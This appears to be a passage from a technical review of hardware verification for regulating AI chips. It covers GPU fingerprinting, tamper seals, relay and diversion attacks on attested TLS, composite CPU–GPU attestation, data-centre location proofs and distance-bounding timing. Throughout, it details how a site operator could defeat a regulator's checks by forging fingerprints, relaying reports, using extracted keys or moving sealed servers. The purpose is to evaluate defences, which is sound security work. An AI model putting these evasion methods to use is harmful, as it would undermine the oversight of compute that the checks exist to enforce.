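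*DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2026 journal version) reports that the method picked the right computer 95.8% of the time among ten with the same NVIDIA graphics card, where guessing would give 10%. Among 23 computers with the same Intel graphics, it was right 63.7% of the time. A larger test used about 370,000 fingerprints, collected from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. With a single enrolment session per device, the closest match was correct only 5.44% of the time. That is a hundred times better than guessing and helps an advertiser who can combine it with other clues, but it is far too weak to identify a chip for a regulator.

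Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by fingerprints instead of keys when checking their location. Before a chip is sold, the regulator would run a fingerprinting program on it with many random starting values, called seeds, and store the results. To check the chip later, the regulator would send it one of these seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the stored one. Each seed gives a different fingerprint and the regulator would use it only once, so the seed works like a nonce.

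Tee and Happel's program makes the GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter. Each processor records the number it finds, which shows its place in the race. The seed determines which thread takes part on each processor and how long it waits first. The program repeats the race over many rounds. Tee and Happel compare two fingerprints by adding up the differences between their entries.

The experiment used 24 rented NVIDIA H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. A single run matched the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Running the program twice and keeping the better match raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. The result is promising for identical data-centre chips, but the sample was small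 and none of the tests involved an adversary.

### Forgery, drift and false matches

Simple replay seems manageable. With a 32-bit seed, recording every possible answer from one chip, at 2.9 seconds each, would take about 395 years, and a second GPU couldn't share the work because its answers would differ. *DrawnApart* offers weaker protection. It calculates that recording the answers to even a small set of 111,110 possible challenges would take over 30 hours. That might deter someone stealing a password, but an operator has the chip for years. The paper's experiments used one fixed challenge, and it leaves protection against replay to future work.

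The regulator must enrol every seed it will use. Enrolling enough seeds to use a new one each day for five years, with eight runs per seed, would take nearly 12 hours per chip. For hourly checks, enrolment would take nearly 12 days per chip.

Imitation is a more serious threat. An operator could collect almost 11 million seeds and fingerprints a year from one chip and train a model to predict the rest. The predictions needn't be perfect, because a check that tolerates noise from a genuine chip will also accept a good approximation. Tee and Happel acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their function to be safe against this attack. They suggest developing many functions and keeping some of them secret from the operator. But the regulator would have to run the secret functions on every chip before sale, since it can't trust an enrolment done later on the operator's machine.

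A fingerprint also doesn't show what firmware the chip runs. If a GPU is in a forbidden configuration and the operator has copied its key, the GPU can still run the fingerprinting program and produce the correct pattern, while the operator uses the copied key to sign a report with good measurements. Both the fingerprint and the report would pass. Fingerprints might replace keys for identifying a chip or checking its location, but they can't make its measurements trustworthy once someone has copied the key.

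Fingerprints may also change over a chip's life. Tee and Happel have not yet tested theirs across transport, power cycles, ageing and a range of temperatures. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* found a different timing pattern stable over six hours at full load, though the two chips it compared were different products. In the longest record, from Laor and colleagues, fingerprints drifted slowly over 130 days but stayed much closer to the same device than to others. Browser updates, which can change the graphics software, reduced the similarity only slightly. A GPU driver update might reduce it more, and a data-centre chip may be in service for five years. The regulator could update its record after each successful check, but an operator who can alter the answers might then gradually move the record towards another chip. Re-enrolling the chip during an inspection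 would be safer.

The acceptable false-match rate depends on how many pairs of chips are compared. Suppose two random chips have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If the regulator challenges a named chip, any one substitute has that chance of matching it, but the operator can choose the substitute. An operator with 200 forbidden chips and 800 compliant ones has 160,000 possible pairs and would expect 0.16 matches. If the regulator finds a smuggled chip and searches for it in a registry of a million, the same rate gives one wrong match on average. Keeping the chance of a wrong match in that search to about 1% requires a rate of one in 100 million.

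No test on 24 chips can establish that. They form only 276 pairs, and even if none matched, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the false-match rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a search of a million chips would return about 10,000 wrong ones. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 million in the same way would take about 300 million pairs, or 24,500 chips. Using four seeds could reduce a 1% rate to one in 100 million if the errors were independent, but two chips that look alike under one seed may well look alike under another.

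Checks can also reject honest chips. Tee and Happel's method misidentified 1.2% of single runs. If honest chips failed at that rate, daily checks on a million chips would produce 12,000 false alarms a day. Accepting the better of two runs reduces false alarms but gives an impostor two attempts. Laor and colleagues found a severe trade-off when they tested whether a fingerprint matched the graphics hardware and software that a visitor's browser reported. With a threshold strict enough to catch 99% of impostors, only 19.4% of honest visits passed.

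For now, a mismatch seems better suited to deciding which chips to inspect than to proving a violation.

### Seals and inspection

Keys and fingerprints identify the silicon, but an inspector sees a package, a board and a serial number. To link these to the silicon, the inspector attaches a trusted device directly to the GPU, reads its key and fingerprint, and records the serial numbers. The inspector then applies a seal with a pattern that is hard to reproduce, such as random flecks in a coating, and photographs it. At the next visit, an intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the package or swapped its contents.

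The seal has to go on before the operator has been alone with the chip, because it can't undo any earlier copying of the chip's key. The best place to apply it is therefore the factory. In Richardson's example, a manufacturer tests a board, installs its keys, mounts it in a case and fills the case with resin. Resin makes repairs very difficult, and it could trap heat around a GPU that uses hundreds of watts. An enclosure with its own cooling might be more practical, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* mentions tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the proposed tools for verification. An enclosure could also destroy the chip's key when someone opens it, whereas a plain seal only leaves evidence for the next inspector.

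The inspector has to examine more seals when the operator has broken fewer of them. If the operator has broken 200 of 1,000 seals, a random sample of 20 will miss them all only about 1% of the time. If it has broken five, the inspector needs to examine about 450 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Some seals will break for innocent reasons, such as repairs. The regulator should stop relying on a chip's reports as soon as its seal breaks, and enrol the chip again with a new owner key if it has spare fuses left.

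A visit also lets the regulator check for copied keys. The inspector disconnects a GPU, and the regulator sends it a challenge over the usual route. Any valid answer must come from a device holding a copy of the GPU's key. A careful operator would program that device not to answer while the GPU is disconnected, so a missing answer proves little.

An intact seal on the package shows that the key and the silicon are still together, but the operator can move a sealed GPU to another building. If the seal also fastens the GPU to its server, the operator has to break the seal to move the GPU alone, but could still move the whole server.

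## Tying the report to the connection, the host and the data centre

A registered key and an intact seal identify the GPU, but the regulator communicates with it only through a program on the operator's host. The regulator opens a network connection to that program, which requests a report from the GPU. The operator can make a substitution at each step. The program that answers may be on a different machine, the GPU that signs may be attached to a different host, and the host may be in a different data centre.

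### Joining a report to an encrypted connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. Every connection starts with a handshake. With the regulator as the client and the operator's host as the server, it goes as follows:

1. The client sends a random number and a public value g^x, which it calculates from a secret number x.
2. The server sends its own random number and a public value g^y. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public value and gets the same shared secret, g^xy, which an eavesdropper can't calculate.
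3. The server sends a certificate containing a public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a closing message to confirm that both saw the same handshake. They then exchange data under keys derived from the shared secret and the handshake messages.

On the web, the certificate shows that an authority has linked the public key to a site's name. Attested TLS uses an attestation report instead. A confidential virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and puts a hash of the public key in a field of the CPU's report that software can fill with any data. It then signs the handshake with the private key. The regulator can infer that the software measured in the report is at the other end of the connection. The CPU signs this report without involving the GPU, but a trustworthy program on the host could then query the GPU for the regulator.

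### Diverted connections and relayed reports

Without a certified name, the regulator knows what software it has reached but not which machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that this allows diversion attacks, in which someone redirects the whole connection to a different genuine machine running the same software. They analysed Intel's RA-TLS, where the server obtains its report before the handshake, and a draft IETF standard, where it does so during the handshake.

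Suppose every host at the site with 1,000 chips runs the same approved monitoring program. The regulator tries to connect to the host of F, a chip in a forbidden configuration, but the operator's network delivers the connection to the host of G, a compliant chip. The report, the temporary key and the connection all match because they come from G's host. Sardar and colleagues warn that an attacker with a single compromised machine anywhere in the world could break every such connection by diverting it to that machine. As with an ordinary relay, the remedy is to compare the machine's identity with a registry.

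In a relay attack on attested TLS, the connection ends at the attacker's program, and only the report comes from a genuine machine. This is worse for the regulator, because the attacker's program can read and change all later traffic, including any records of the GPU's activity. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used the protocol checker ProVerif to look for relays when the server obtains its report during the handshake. They started from a model in which diversion attacks were already fixed, so any relay they found would be a separate problem.

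Their test compares keys. If a client accepts a report on one connection, and the server made that report for a connection with a different key, somebody has relayed it. A TLS connection has three secrets to which a report could be tied:

| Level | Secret | What it depends on | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret | The public values g^x and g^y | Nothing directly; the other keys derive from it |
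| 2 | Handshake key | The shared secret and both sides' complete opening messages | The client's closing handshake message |
| 3 | Application key | The shared secret and every message up to the server's closing one | The data that the client sends afterwards |

A report tied to the connection at level 3 is also tied at levels 2 and 1. In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, Sardar (2026) explains that level 2 isn't enough because the handshake key is created before the server authenticates itself and doesn't encrypt the secrets that the client wants to protect.

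The team tested seven options for the contents of the report's free field, as well as a design of their own. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026), an IETF draft that accompanies the research, gives the results.

| What the report contains | Known use | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS random number | Meta's private AI service, originally | None |
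| A separate attestation nonce | | None |
| An early exporter | | 1 |
| The server's temporary public key | | None |
| Nonce and early exporter | | 1 |
| Nonce and temporary public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, Meta's updated specification | None |
| Nonce, temporary public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft | 1 |
| The team's own proposal | | 2 |

As in the basic relay, a nonce fails because the returned report contains no information about the attacker's connection to the client.

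The early exporter is better because both sides calculate it from the client's opening message, so an attacker who opens a separate connection to the genuine machine will get a different value. An attacker who copied the client's opening message would get the right value, but couldn't decrypt the server's reply without the client's secret x. However, the exporter doesn't cover the server's opening message, which the handshake key also depends on.

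Level 3 seems impossible to achieve during the handshake. The application key depends on all the server's handshake messages, including the one that contains the report, so the report would have to include a value that can't exist until the report is finished.

### When the temporary key has leaked

Putting the temporary public key in the report looks like a good defence, because the attacker can't sign the handshake without the matching private key. The ProVerif analysis assumes that the attacker has obtained that private key. The relay then works even if the report also contains a nonce:

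1. The regulator opens a connection and sends a nonce, but the operator's own program receives them.
2. That program opens a second connection to a genuine machine and sends the same nonce.
3. The genuine machine returns a report containing the nonce and its temporary public key.
4. The operator's program passes the report to the regulator and signs the first handshake with the leaked private key.

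The regulator finds a genuine report, the right nonce and a valid signature, but it now shares its connection keys with the operator's program. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's mailing lists, Sardar (2026) acknowledges that any binding to the server's public key depends on the private key staying secret. He argues that the attestation then adds little security and gives users false confidence.

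Sakurai takes the opposite view and sets aside most such leaks. Confidential computing was never meant to fix bugs in the customer's own program. Flaws in the protected hardware or firmware either show up in the report or, if nobody knows about them, defeat the whole system anyway. That leaves physical attacks, which a trustworthy owner can keep out of its building. On this view, a cloud customer who knows that a trustworthy organisation owns the machine needn't worry about the relay.

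In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a later version of the IETF draft, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can know a key without stealing it. The CPU's firmware or protected software manages the attestation key, but ordinary software in the virtual machine generates the temporary key. The temporary key may be predictable if that software has a poor source of random numbers, or if its generator repeats itself because someone has copied the virtual machine or restored an old state. For example, some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. They concede that this flaw doesn't show that any particular attested TLS system was broken. But a valid report doesn't show how the machine made its temporary key or who else has a copy.

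The objection is reasonable for a customer of a reputable cloud company, but much weaker for a regulator, because the operator may have written the program in the virtual machine and can then make it reveal its key. Even if the regulator insists on an approved program, the operator still has the machine on its own premises. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. If an operator can do that, it is reasonable to assume that a temporary key could leak.

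### Moving attestation to after the handshake

Several developers responded to the findings during 2026. In February, Cocos AI, which makes a confidential computing system for AI, publicly acknowledged the attack. On 26 March the flaw was listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel processors. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own implementation on 22 July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn the next day.

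Cocos AI kept its attestation inside the handshake but redesigned it. Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* reports that the new version reaches level 2. In August the company published two more advisories, each with a severity of 9.1. One concerned AMD reports whose free field was empty or missing, which Cocos AI's software could accept. Such reports lack the binding, so the verifier must reject them for the binding to be of any use.

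Another company, Privasys, archived its in-handshake code on 4 September and moved attestation to after the handshake. At that point, both sides can derive a new exporter that depends on the connection's secrets and the completed handshake. The server puts this exporter in its report, and the client compares it with its own. An attacker with one connection to the regulator and another to a genuine machine has two different exporters. The genuine machine's report contains the wrong one for the regulator's connection, and a leaked temporary key doesn't help. (This still requires the genuine machine's program to request reports only for its own connections.)

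In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake. He co-wrote the IETF draft that proposes it, so he isn't neutral, but the companies' own advisories support his criticism of the alternative. Attesting after the handshake also suits a regulator that checks repeatedly, because the regulator can request a new report over the same connection at any time.

The dispute was unresolved in September 2026. A successor to the withdrawn IETF draft keeps a report in the handshake, with a new binding, and adds further reports afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding still doesn't involve a shared secret, and that if the later reports do prevent relays, the one in the handshake is unnecessary. In their analysis, both Contrast and Meta's service remained vulnerable.

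*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), published the same month, describes a different design, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's public value g^y in the report. The client calculates the same hash from the handshake it saw. The TLS library needs no changes, because g^y is public and a separate component in the virtual machine can observe it. An attacker who relays the report has to relay g^y too, and can't calculate the shared secret without y. This works only if y stays secret and the approved operating system in the virtual machine attests only public values it generated itself.

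### Which host the GPU is attached to

Suppose the regulator now has a secure connection to an approved program in a confidential virtual machine. The program asks a GPU for a report and forwards it. The GPU's report doesn't identify the CPU or the virtual machine that requested it, so it could have come from a GPU attached to another host. Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own.

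Putting information about the host in the GPU's nonce doesn't fix this, because a GPU signs whatever nonce its host supplies. Using one nonce for the CPU's and GPU's reports has the same weakness, because it shows only that both reports are recent.

The encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU provides a better link. The approved program can check the GPU's certificates, set up a session with that GPU, and put the GPU's identity in the free field of the CPU's report. The regulator can then infer that the program has a session with that GPU, because the CPU's report shows that the approved program is running, and that program reports a GPU's identity only if it has a session with that GPU. A customer can rely on the same reasoning to send a job's data to one particular GPU.

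Such a session would also help with the time between checks, because the program would detect any reset and could report it to the regulator. In confidential mode, the H100 allows only one driver load per start, which should prevent the operator from using the GPU from another virtual machine without ending the session. The regulator would have to require the program to run whenever the GPU is used, and the operator's jobs would have to run in the same virtual machine as the program.

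All of this depends on the CPU's report being genuine. An operator who has extracted the CPU's attestation key can forge a CPU report showing the approved program in a session with G. The operator then needs only a real report from G, which G will sign for any host.

### What a combined CPU and GPU token adds

Composite attestation merges the reports from a machine's CPU and GPUs into a single result. In May 2026 engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a draft format for this, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). It describes a token with an overall status and separate sections for the Intel processor, the virtual machine and each GPU. The token can also include a temporary public key for sending secrets to the machine. A customer is supposed to release those secrets only if every component passes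 and all of them are bound together.

For a regulator, the most useful part is a claim about whether the components are provably bound to one another, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The claim is optional, and the draft defines what it means but not how the verification service should establish it. A regulator would therefore need to know what evidence a particular service requires before it writes "true". The token can also contain unique identifiers for the CPU's platform and for the GPU, so checking them against a registry of which GPUs belong with which CPU could reveal a GPU reported with the wrong one.

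The draft makes two assumptions that fit a rented machine better than a training cluster. The first is that the hardware stays the same after setup. Kostal and colleagues require the platform to block changes such as plugging in another GPU, because the token describes the machine only at the time of the check. The second is that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink. Training a large model depends on constant exchanges between GPUs, so the draft doesn't cover the jobs a regulator is most likely to care about. It also applies only to machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the May version was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

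The sample token in the draft shows why a regulator should check more than the overall status. That status is favourable, although the CPU section lists the CPU's security level as out of date and cites two Intel security advisories. Two groups of GPU measurements, one of them for the fuses, have no reference values to match. The token is also valid for eight hours, compared with five minutes for the Intel sample token discussed earlier. The values are only illustrative, but a regulator would have to set its own rules for each of them.

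### Data Center Execution Assurance

Even a perfect link between the CPU and the GPU doesn't show which building they are in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to add evidence of their location, because a customer's confidential virtual machine might be running where someone can open the computer and attack it physically.

DCEA relies on two independent authorities, or roots of trust. The CPU's manufacturer certifies the key that signs the virtual machine's report, and the data centre's owner certifies that the server's TPM belongs to a machine on its premises. DCEA needs both because the CPU's report doesn't show where the machine is, and the TPM's report doesn't show that a particular virtual machine is running there.

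An attacker can exploit this by combining evidence from two machines, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs the virtual machine on a computer within reach and obtains a genuine CPU report. The attacker's software then forwards the TPM request to a server in a reputable data centre and obtains a genuine TPM report. Both reports contain the verifier's nonce and have valid signatures. A verifier that checks the reports separately will conclude that the virtual machine is in the data centre.

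To prevent this, DCEA connects the two reports in several steps. In the stronger of its two versions, for a server whose host software the verifier doesn't trust, they are:

1. As the server starts, it records hashes of its firmware and host operating system in the TPM. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds hashes of the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and of a program that acts as a virtual TPM.
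2. The virtual TPM creates its own attestation key. The key works only while the physical TPM contains the approved hashes, so changing the host software makes the key unusable.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. This connects the virtual TPM to a chip that the data centre's owner has certified.
4. The virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its CPU report.
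5. The verifier checks the nonces, both certificate chains and the key hash. It also compares the measurements of the virtual machine's start-up that appear in both reports.

In a simple mix-and-match attack, the key hash in the CPU's report doesn't match the key that signed the other report. If the two virtual machines started different software, their measurements don't match either. But Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that machines with identical software produce identical measurements, so comparing measurements can't identify a machine.

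In a more elaborate attack, the attacker's host connects the virtual machine to the distant server's virtual TPM from the start. The virtual machine then puts the distant key's hash in its own report, and the hashes match. The defence then depends on the distant server's host software. The virtual TPM's key is usable only while that software is unmodified, which helps as long as the approved software refuses requests on behalf of virtual machines elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the design ties the virtual machine and the virtual TPM to the same physical machine, assuming the attacker controls the host's software but can't tamper with its hardware.

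The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's current processors lack the run-time measurements that the comparison needs. The prototype covers only the CPU and the virtual machine, so a GPU would need its own link to them.

In the version for ordinary cloud customers, the provider manages the building, the host software and the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues describe the guarantee there as weaker, because it depends on how honestly the provider runs its systems. Both versions assume that the data centre's owner certifies only TPMs that are on its premises and doesn't attack its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues justify these assumptions with the familiar economic argument that a cloud company has too much reputation to lose.

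### Other ways to vouch for a machine

TEE Anchor, in which an organisation signs a certificate for each of its CPUs, depends on the owner in the same way but doesn't need a TPM. Sakurai argues that this makes it faster and removes a possible target for attacks. The DCEA prototype takes about 550 milliseconds to produce a report from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one, far longer than TEE Anchor's certificate check. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers an attack, without waiting for the CPU's manufacturer. But the certificate covers only the CPU's identity, while DCEA also gives evidence about the host's software, which is useful if the owner is honest and someone else has taken over the host.

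*PRA-TLS* covers a different link, between a protected program and the ordinary program that calls it. A trusted background program measures the caller, and a TPM signs measurements of the system software. The encrypted nonce described earlier shows that the background program is on the same machine as the protected program. The design assumes that nobody compromises the operating system kernel or the background program while they run, or moves the TPM to another machine. It was built for Intel's older enclaves and doesn't cover GPUs.

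Sakurai also discusses the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that jointly keeps a register of CPUs and their physical locations. To register a machine, members may see it in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation certify its own machines. The extra cost may well be worthwhile for a treaty between states that don't trust one another, because no single owner can add a machine alone.

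### When the site's owner is under inspection

The operator of the site with 1,000 chips may own the building, the hosts and the network, in which case several assumptions behind these designs fail or someone else must enforce them.

| Assumption | Where it matters | When the operator is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips | All the designs | Holds if the regulator trusts the manufacturer |
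| The CPU's attestation key stays in the hardware | Attested TLS, composite attestation, DCEA | Fails if the operator can extract it, as researchers have done on Intel machines |
| The program in the virtual machine keeps its keys secret | Attested TLS | Plausible only for a program that the regulator has approved, and only without physical attacks |
| The hardware doesn't change after the check | Composite attestation | Needs seals or repeated checks |
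| The site's owner issues honest certificates | DCEA, TEE Anchor | Fails |
| The TPM stays in its machine | DCEA, PRA-TLS | Needs a seal |
| The running kernel is uncompromised | PRA-TLS | Doubtful |

The owner's certificates are the easiest of these to replace. DCEA and TEE Anchor both work with any issuer that the verifier trusts, so the regulator could issue the certificates itself. An inspector would visit the site, read the identities of the CPU, TPM and GPUs in each server through a direct connection, and sign a certificate that lists them together. If the operator then tried to certify a machine in another building, or paired a registered GPU with an unregistered host, the mismatch would show up in the reports. Rezabek and colleagues similarly suggest that, in private data centres, an outside authority could vouch for machines in tamper-evident enclosures with records of any intrusion.

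Physical attacks are harder to deal with. DCEA's proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. The argument for that assumption relies on the operator's economic incentives, which favour tampering when the operator has a forbidden training run to hide. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the weakness in its current CPUs with an update. For now, the CPU's report is only as reliable as the enclosure around the server. If the regulator has to seal the whole server anyway, the seal already shows which GPUs are in it. The cryptographic links would then mainly protect against changes to the host's software, which an operator can make without breaking the seal.

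An inspector's certificate also records only where the server was on the day of the visit. If the operator moved the whole sealed server the next morning, every key, certificate and measurement would still be valid.

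## Timing the answer to limit how far away the chip is

Moving the server would change how long its answers take to arrive. A regulator can send a challenge from a known place, time the answer, and calculate the farthest away the answering device could be, because no operator can make a signal travel faster than light.

Let RTT be the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the answer. Let t be the shortest time in which any device could process the challenge, and v the speed of the signal. The signal had at most RTT − t for travelling and covered the distance d twice, so

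d ≤ v(RTT − t)/2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore means the device could be up to 100 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and routers add delays. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so the regulator should allow 150 km per millisecond for an operator with its own microwave link.

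| Round trip left after subtracting t | Greatest distance in fibre | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | 15 km |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | 150 m |
| 20 nanoseconds | 2 m | 3 m |

If the regulator subtracts too much time for processing, it will underestimate how far away the chip could be. Suppose it allows 5 milliseconds for a signature that can be made in 1, and an answer arrives after 6. The regulator concludes that the signal travelled for 1 millisecond and that the chip is within 100 km. In fact the signal may have travelled for 5 milliseconds, so the operator could have put the chip 500 km away, 400 km beyond the regulator's estimate.

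Subtracting nothing would give a limit of 600 km, which is looser but always safe. It may also be the only safe choice, because t could be shorter than the chip's usual signing time. The operator might run the chip faster than normal, and an operator who has copied the key can sign on whatever computer is fastest.

### Keeping the signature out of the timed part

Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way to time the answer without timing the signature. In the protocol they published in 1993, *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, the timed part consists of single bits:

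1. The chip draws k secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, such as a hash of the bits together with some extra random data. The commitment fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts its clock.
3. The chip combines that bit with its first secret bit by exclusive-or and returns the result at once. The verifier stops its clock.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other secret bits.
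5. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of all the challenges and replies. The verifier doesn't time this step.

A simple circuit can compute an exclusive-or in about a nanosecond, so t is close to zero. The signature can take half a second without affecting the calculated distance.

A chip that is too far away would have to send each reply before the challenge reached it. It has already committed to its secret bits, so it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing 20 replies in a row correctly is about one in a million.

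Brands and Chaum used single bits because a long message takes time to send, and a cheat might gain a little by starting to answer before it ends. That gain matters for a door lock that has to check whether a card is within a few metres, but it hardly matters for a regulator who wants to know which country a chip is in. Sending 128 bits over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes 128 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a distance of 13 metres.

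Longer messages also work better over the internet, where delays vary from moment to moment. The verifier can repeat the exchange many times and use the fastest reply, because nobody can guess a 128-bit reply. This wouldn't work with single-bit replies, since a cheat would guess half of them correctly.

### Relay, collusion and hijacking

In a relay fraud, which cryptographers call mafia fraud, a device near the verifier passes messages to and from a distant chip that follows the protocol. The nearby device has to reply to the verifier before it can receive the chip's answer. It could send the chip a guessed challenge early and work out the secret bit from the answer. It could then reply correctly to the verifier, but the chip would later sign the guessed challenge, which differs from the real one half the time, so each bit still halves the chance of success.

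In collusion fraud, also called terrorist fraud, the distant party gives its accomplice the secret bits in advance, the accomplice answers quickly, and the distant party signs the record afterwards. Brands and Chaum's protocol doesn't prevent this.

Whether the operator can collude with its own GPU depends on where the secret bits are kept. If the GPU generates them in protected hardware and answers the challenges itself, the operator never has them and can't give them away. If the host's software does the fast part and the GPU only signs at the end, the operator can run that software on a computer next to the verifier. An ordinary attestation report would also be a poor final signature, because the host could have the GPU sign a hash of an exchange the GPU took no part in. A distance-bounding GPU would need a separate signature type that its firmware produces only for exchanges the GPU has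 carried out.

In a hijacking attack, an honest chip near the verifier answers the fast challenges. The attacker then blocks that chip's signature and submits one over the same record, made with a key whose owner is far away. The verifier wrongly concludes that this owner is nearby. Chips can prevent this by including their identity in the commitment, so that revealing the secret bits also reveals which chip generated them.

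### Timing security chips anyway

The TPMs of 2008 had no command for a fast exchange, so a verifier had to time the TPM's signature instead. Parno considered this infeasible. A TPM took half a second or more to identify itself, and the delay varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands, so the verifier could not simply subtract it. Every 10 milliseconds of uncertainty in the delay adds 1,000 km of fibre to the uncertainty in the TPM's distance.

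Three years later, Fink, Sherman and colleagues tried it anyway in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011). They considered a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal. The attacker steals the kiosk, puts an imposter in its place, and has the imposter forward every challenge to the stolen machine. Unlike Alice in Parno's version of the cuckoo attack, the user already knows the kiosk's public key. The user is therefore in a similar position to a regulator whose registered chip has moved, since both receive answers made with the right key by a device that is in the wrong place.

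The user carries a smart card that requests a signed reading of the TPM's own clock, then a series of signed reports from the TPM, and then a second clock reading. The card sends each nonce only after receiving the previous answer, so the requests can't overlap. If the signatures are valid and the total time matches timings taken earlier in clean conditions, the card sends the kiosk a passphrase to show the user. Otherwise it sends a different passphrase as a warning.

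Repeating the request makes a small delay easier to detect, because a detour adds time to every exchange. In the experiments, 200 requests to a TPM in a Dell desktop took about 149 seconds, or three-quarters of a second each. The totals were so consistent that Fink and colleagues calculated, at 95% confidence, that an imposter could add only about 0.8 milliseconds to the whole series without detection. To forward 1.5 megabytes of messages in that time, the imposter would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. They argue that only a cable could carry this, and that somebody inspecting the kiosk would see the cable.

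The calculation considers the speed of the attacker's link but leaves out travel time, which would be the more useful limit in a data centre full of fast fibre. Spread over 200 exchanges, 0.8 milliseconds allows about 4 microseconds each, enough for a signal to travel through roughly 400 metres of fibre and back.

That figure is too optimistic because it was calculated from only the largest cluster of the TPM's totals. Those totals fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, probably because of how the operating system scheduled the test program. The smart card's totals fell into clusters 0.6 seconds apart. A verifier that accepted an extra delay equal to the gap between clusters would allow a distance of about 2 km for the TPM and 300 km for the card. Fink and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters make false alarms likely. They timed the two halves of the path separately and did not test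 the complete system. They also assumed that the stolen TPM, including its clock, was working correctly.

### Landmark servers and intersecting circles

A regulator can time a chip's answers over the internet, even though it can't put a smart card in every server. In ping-based location verification, the regulator sets up landmark servers at known places. Each landmark sends the chip new nonces and times the replies. The fastest reply gives the radius of a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

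Suppose a data centre is on the straight line between landmark A, 60 km away, and landmark B, 80 km away. The replies would take 0.6 and 0.8 milliseconds over perfectly direct fibre, and the two circles would touch at a single point. If each reply takes 0.1 milliseconds longer, the radii are 70 and 90 km, and the circles overlap in an area about 20 km wide and 77 km long.

Now suppose the operator adds a millisecond to its replies to A. The radius of A's circle grows by 100 km and the overlap gets larger, but the chip is still inside it. A relay can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast answer proves that the answering device is near. A slow answer could mean that the chip is far away, the network is busy, or the operator is delaying the reply.

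The regulator therefore shouldn't treat delay as a measure of distance. Some geolocation programs do, choosing the position that best fits all the delays, but an operator can shift that position by delaying some replies more than others. Slow replies to a landmark in a forbidden country also don't establish that the chip is outside that country. The regulator has to put landmarks near the places where chips are allowed to be and require a fast reply to at least one of them.

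This is easy for a site in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark over fibre. A limit of 10 milliseconds would leave plenty of room for ordinary network delays and still rule out all of mainland China, even if the operator had a faster radio link. At a site 30 km from the border of a forbidden country, the limit would have to be about 0.3 milliseconds, and the landmark would have to be very close to the site.

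Timing over a network can't distinguish two racks, because moving a chip two metres changes the round trip by only 20 nanoseconds. Even the 264-microsecond local round trip that Ozga and colleagues cited is consistent with a distance of 26 km. To know which rack a chip is in, the regulator needs a seal or dedicated timing hardware on a direct cable.

Precise timing also doesn't help if someone has copied the chip's key, because a computer beside the landmark can use the copy to answer every ping. That computer may also sign faster than the GPU's security processor, in which case a regulator that subtracts the GPU's signing time could calculate a negative distance. Tee and Happel hope to solve the problem of copied keys with fingerprints.

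### Tests on rented GPUs

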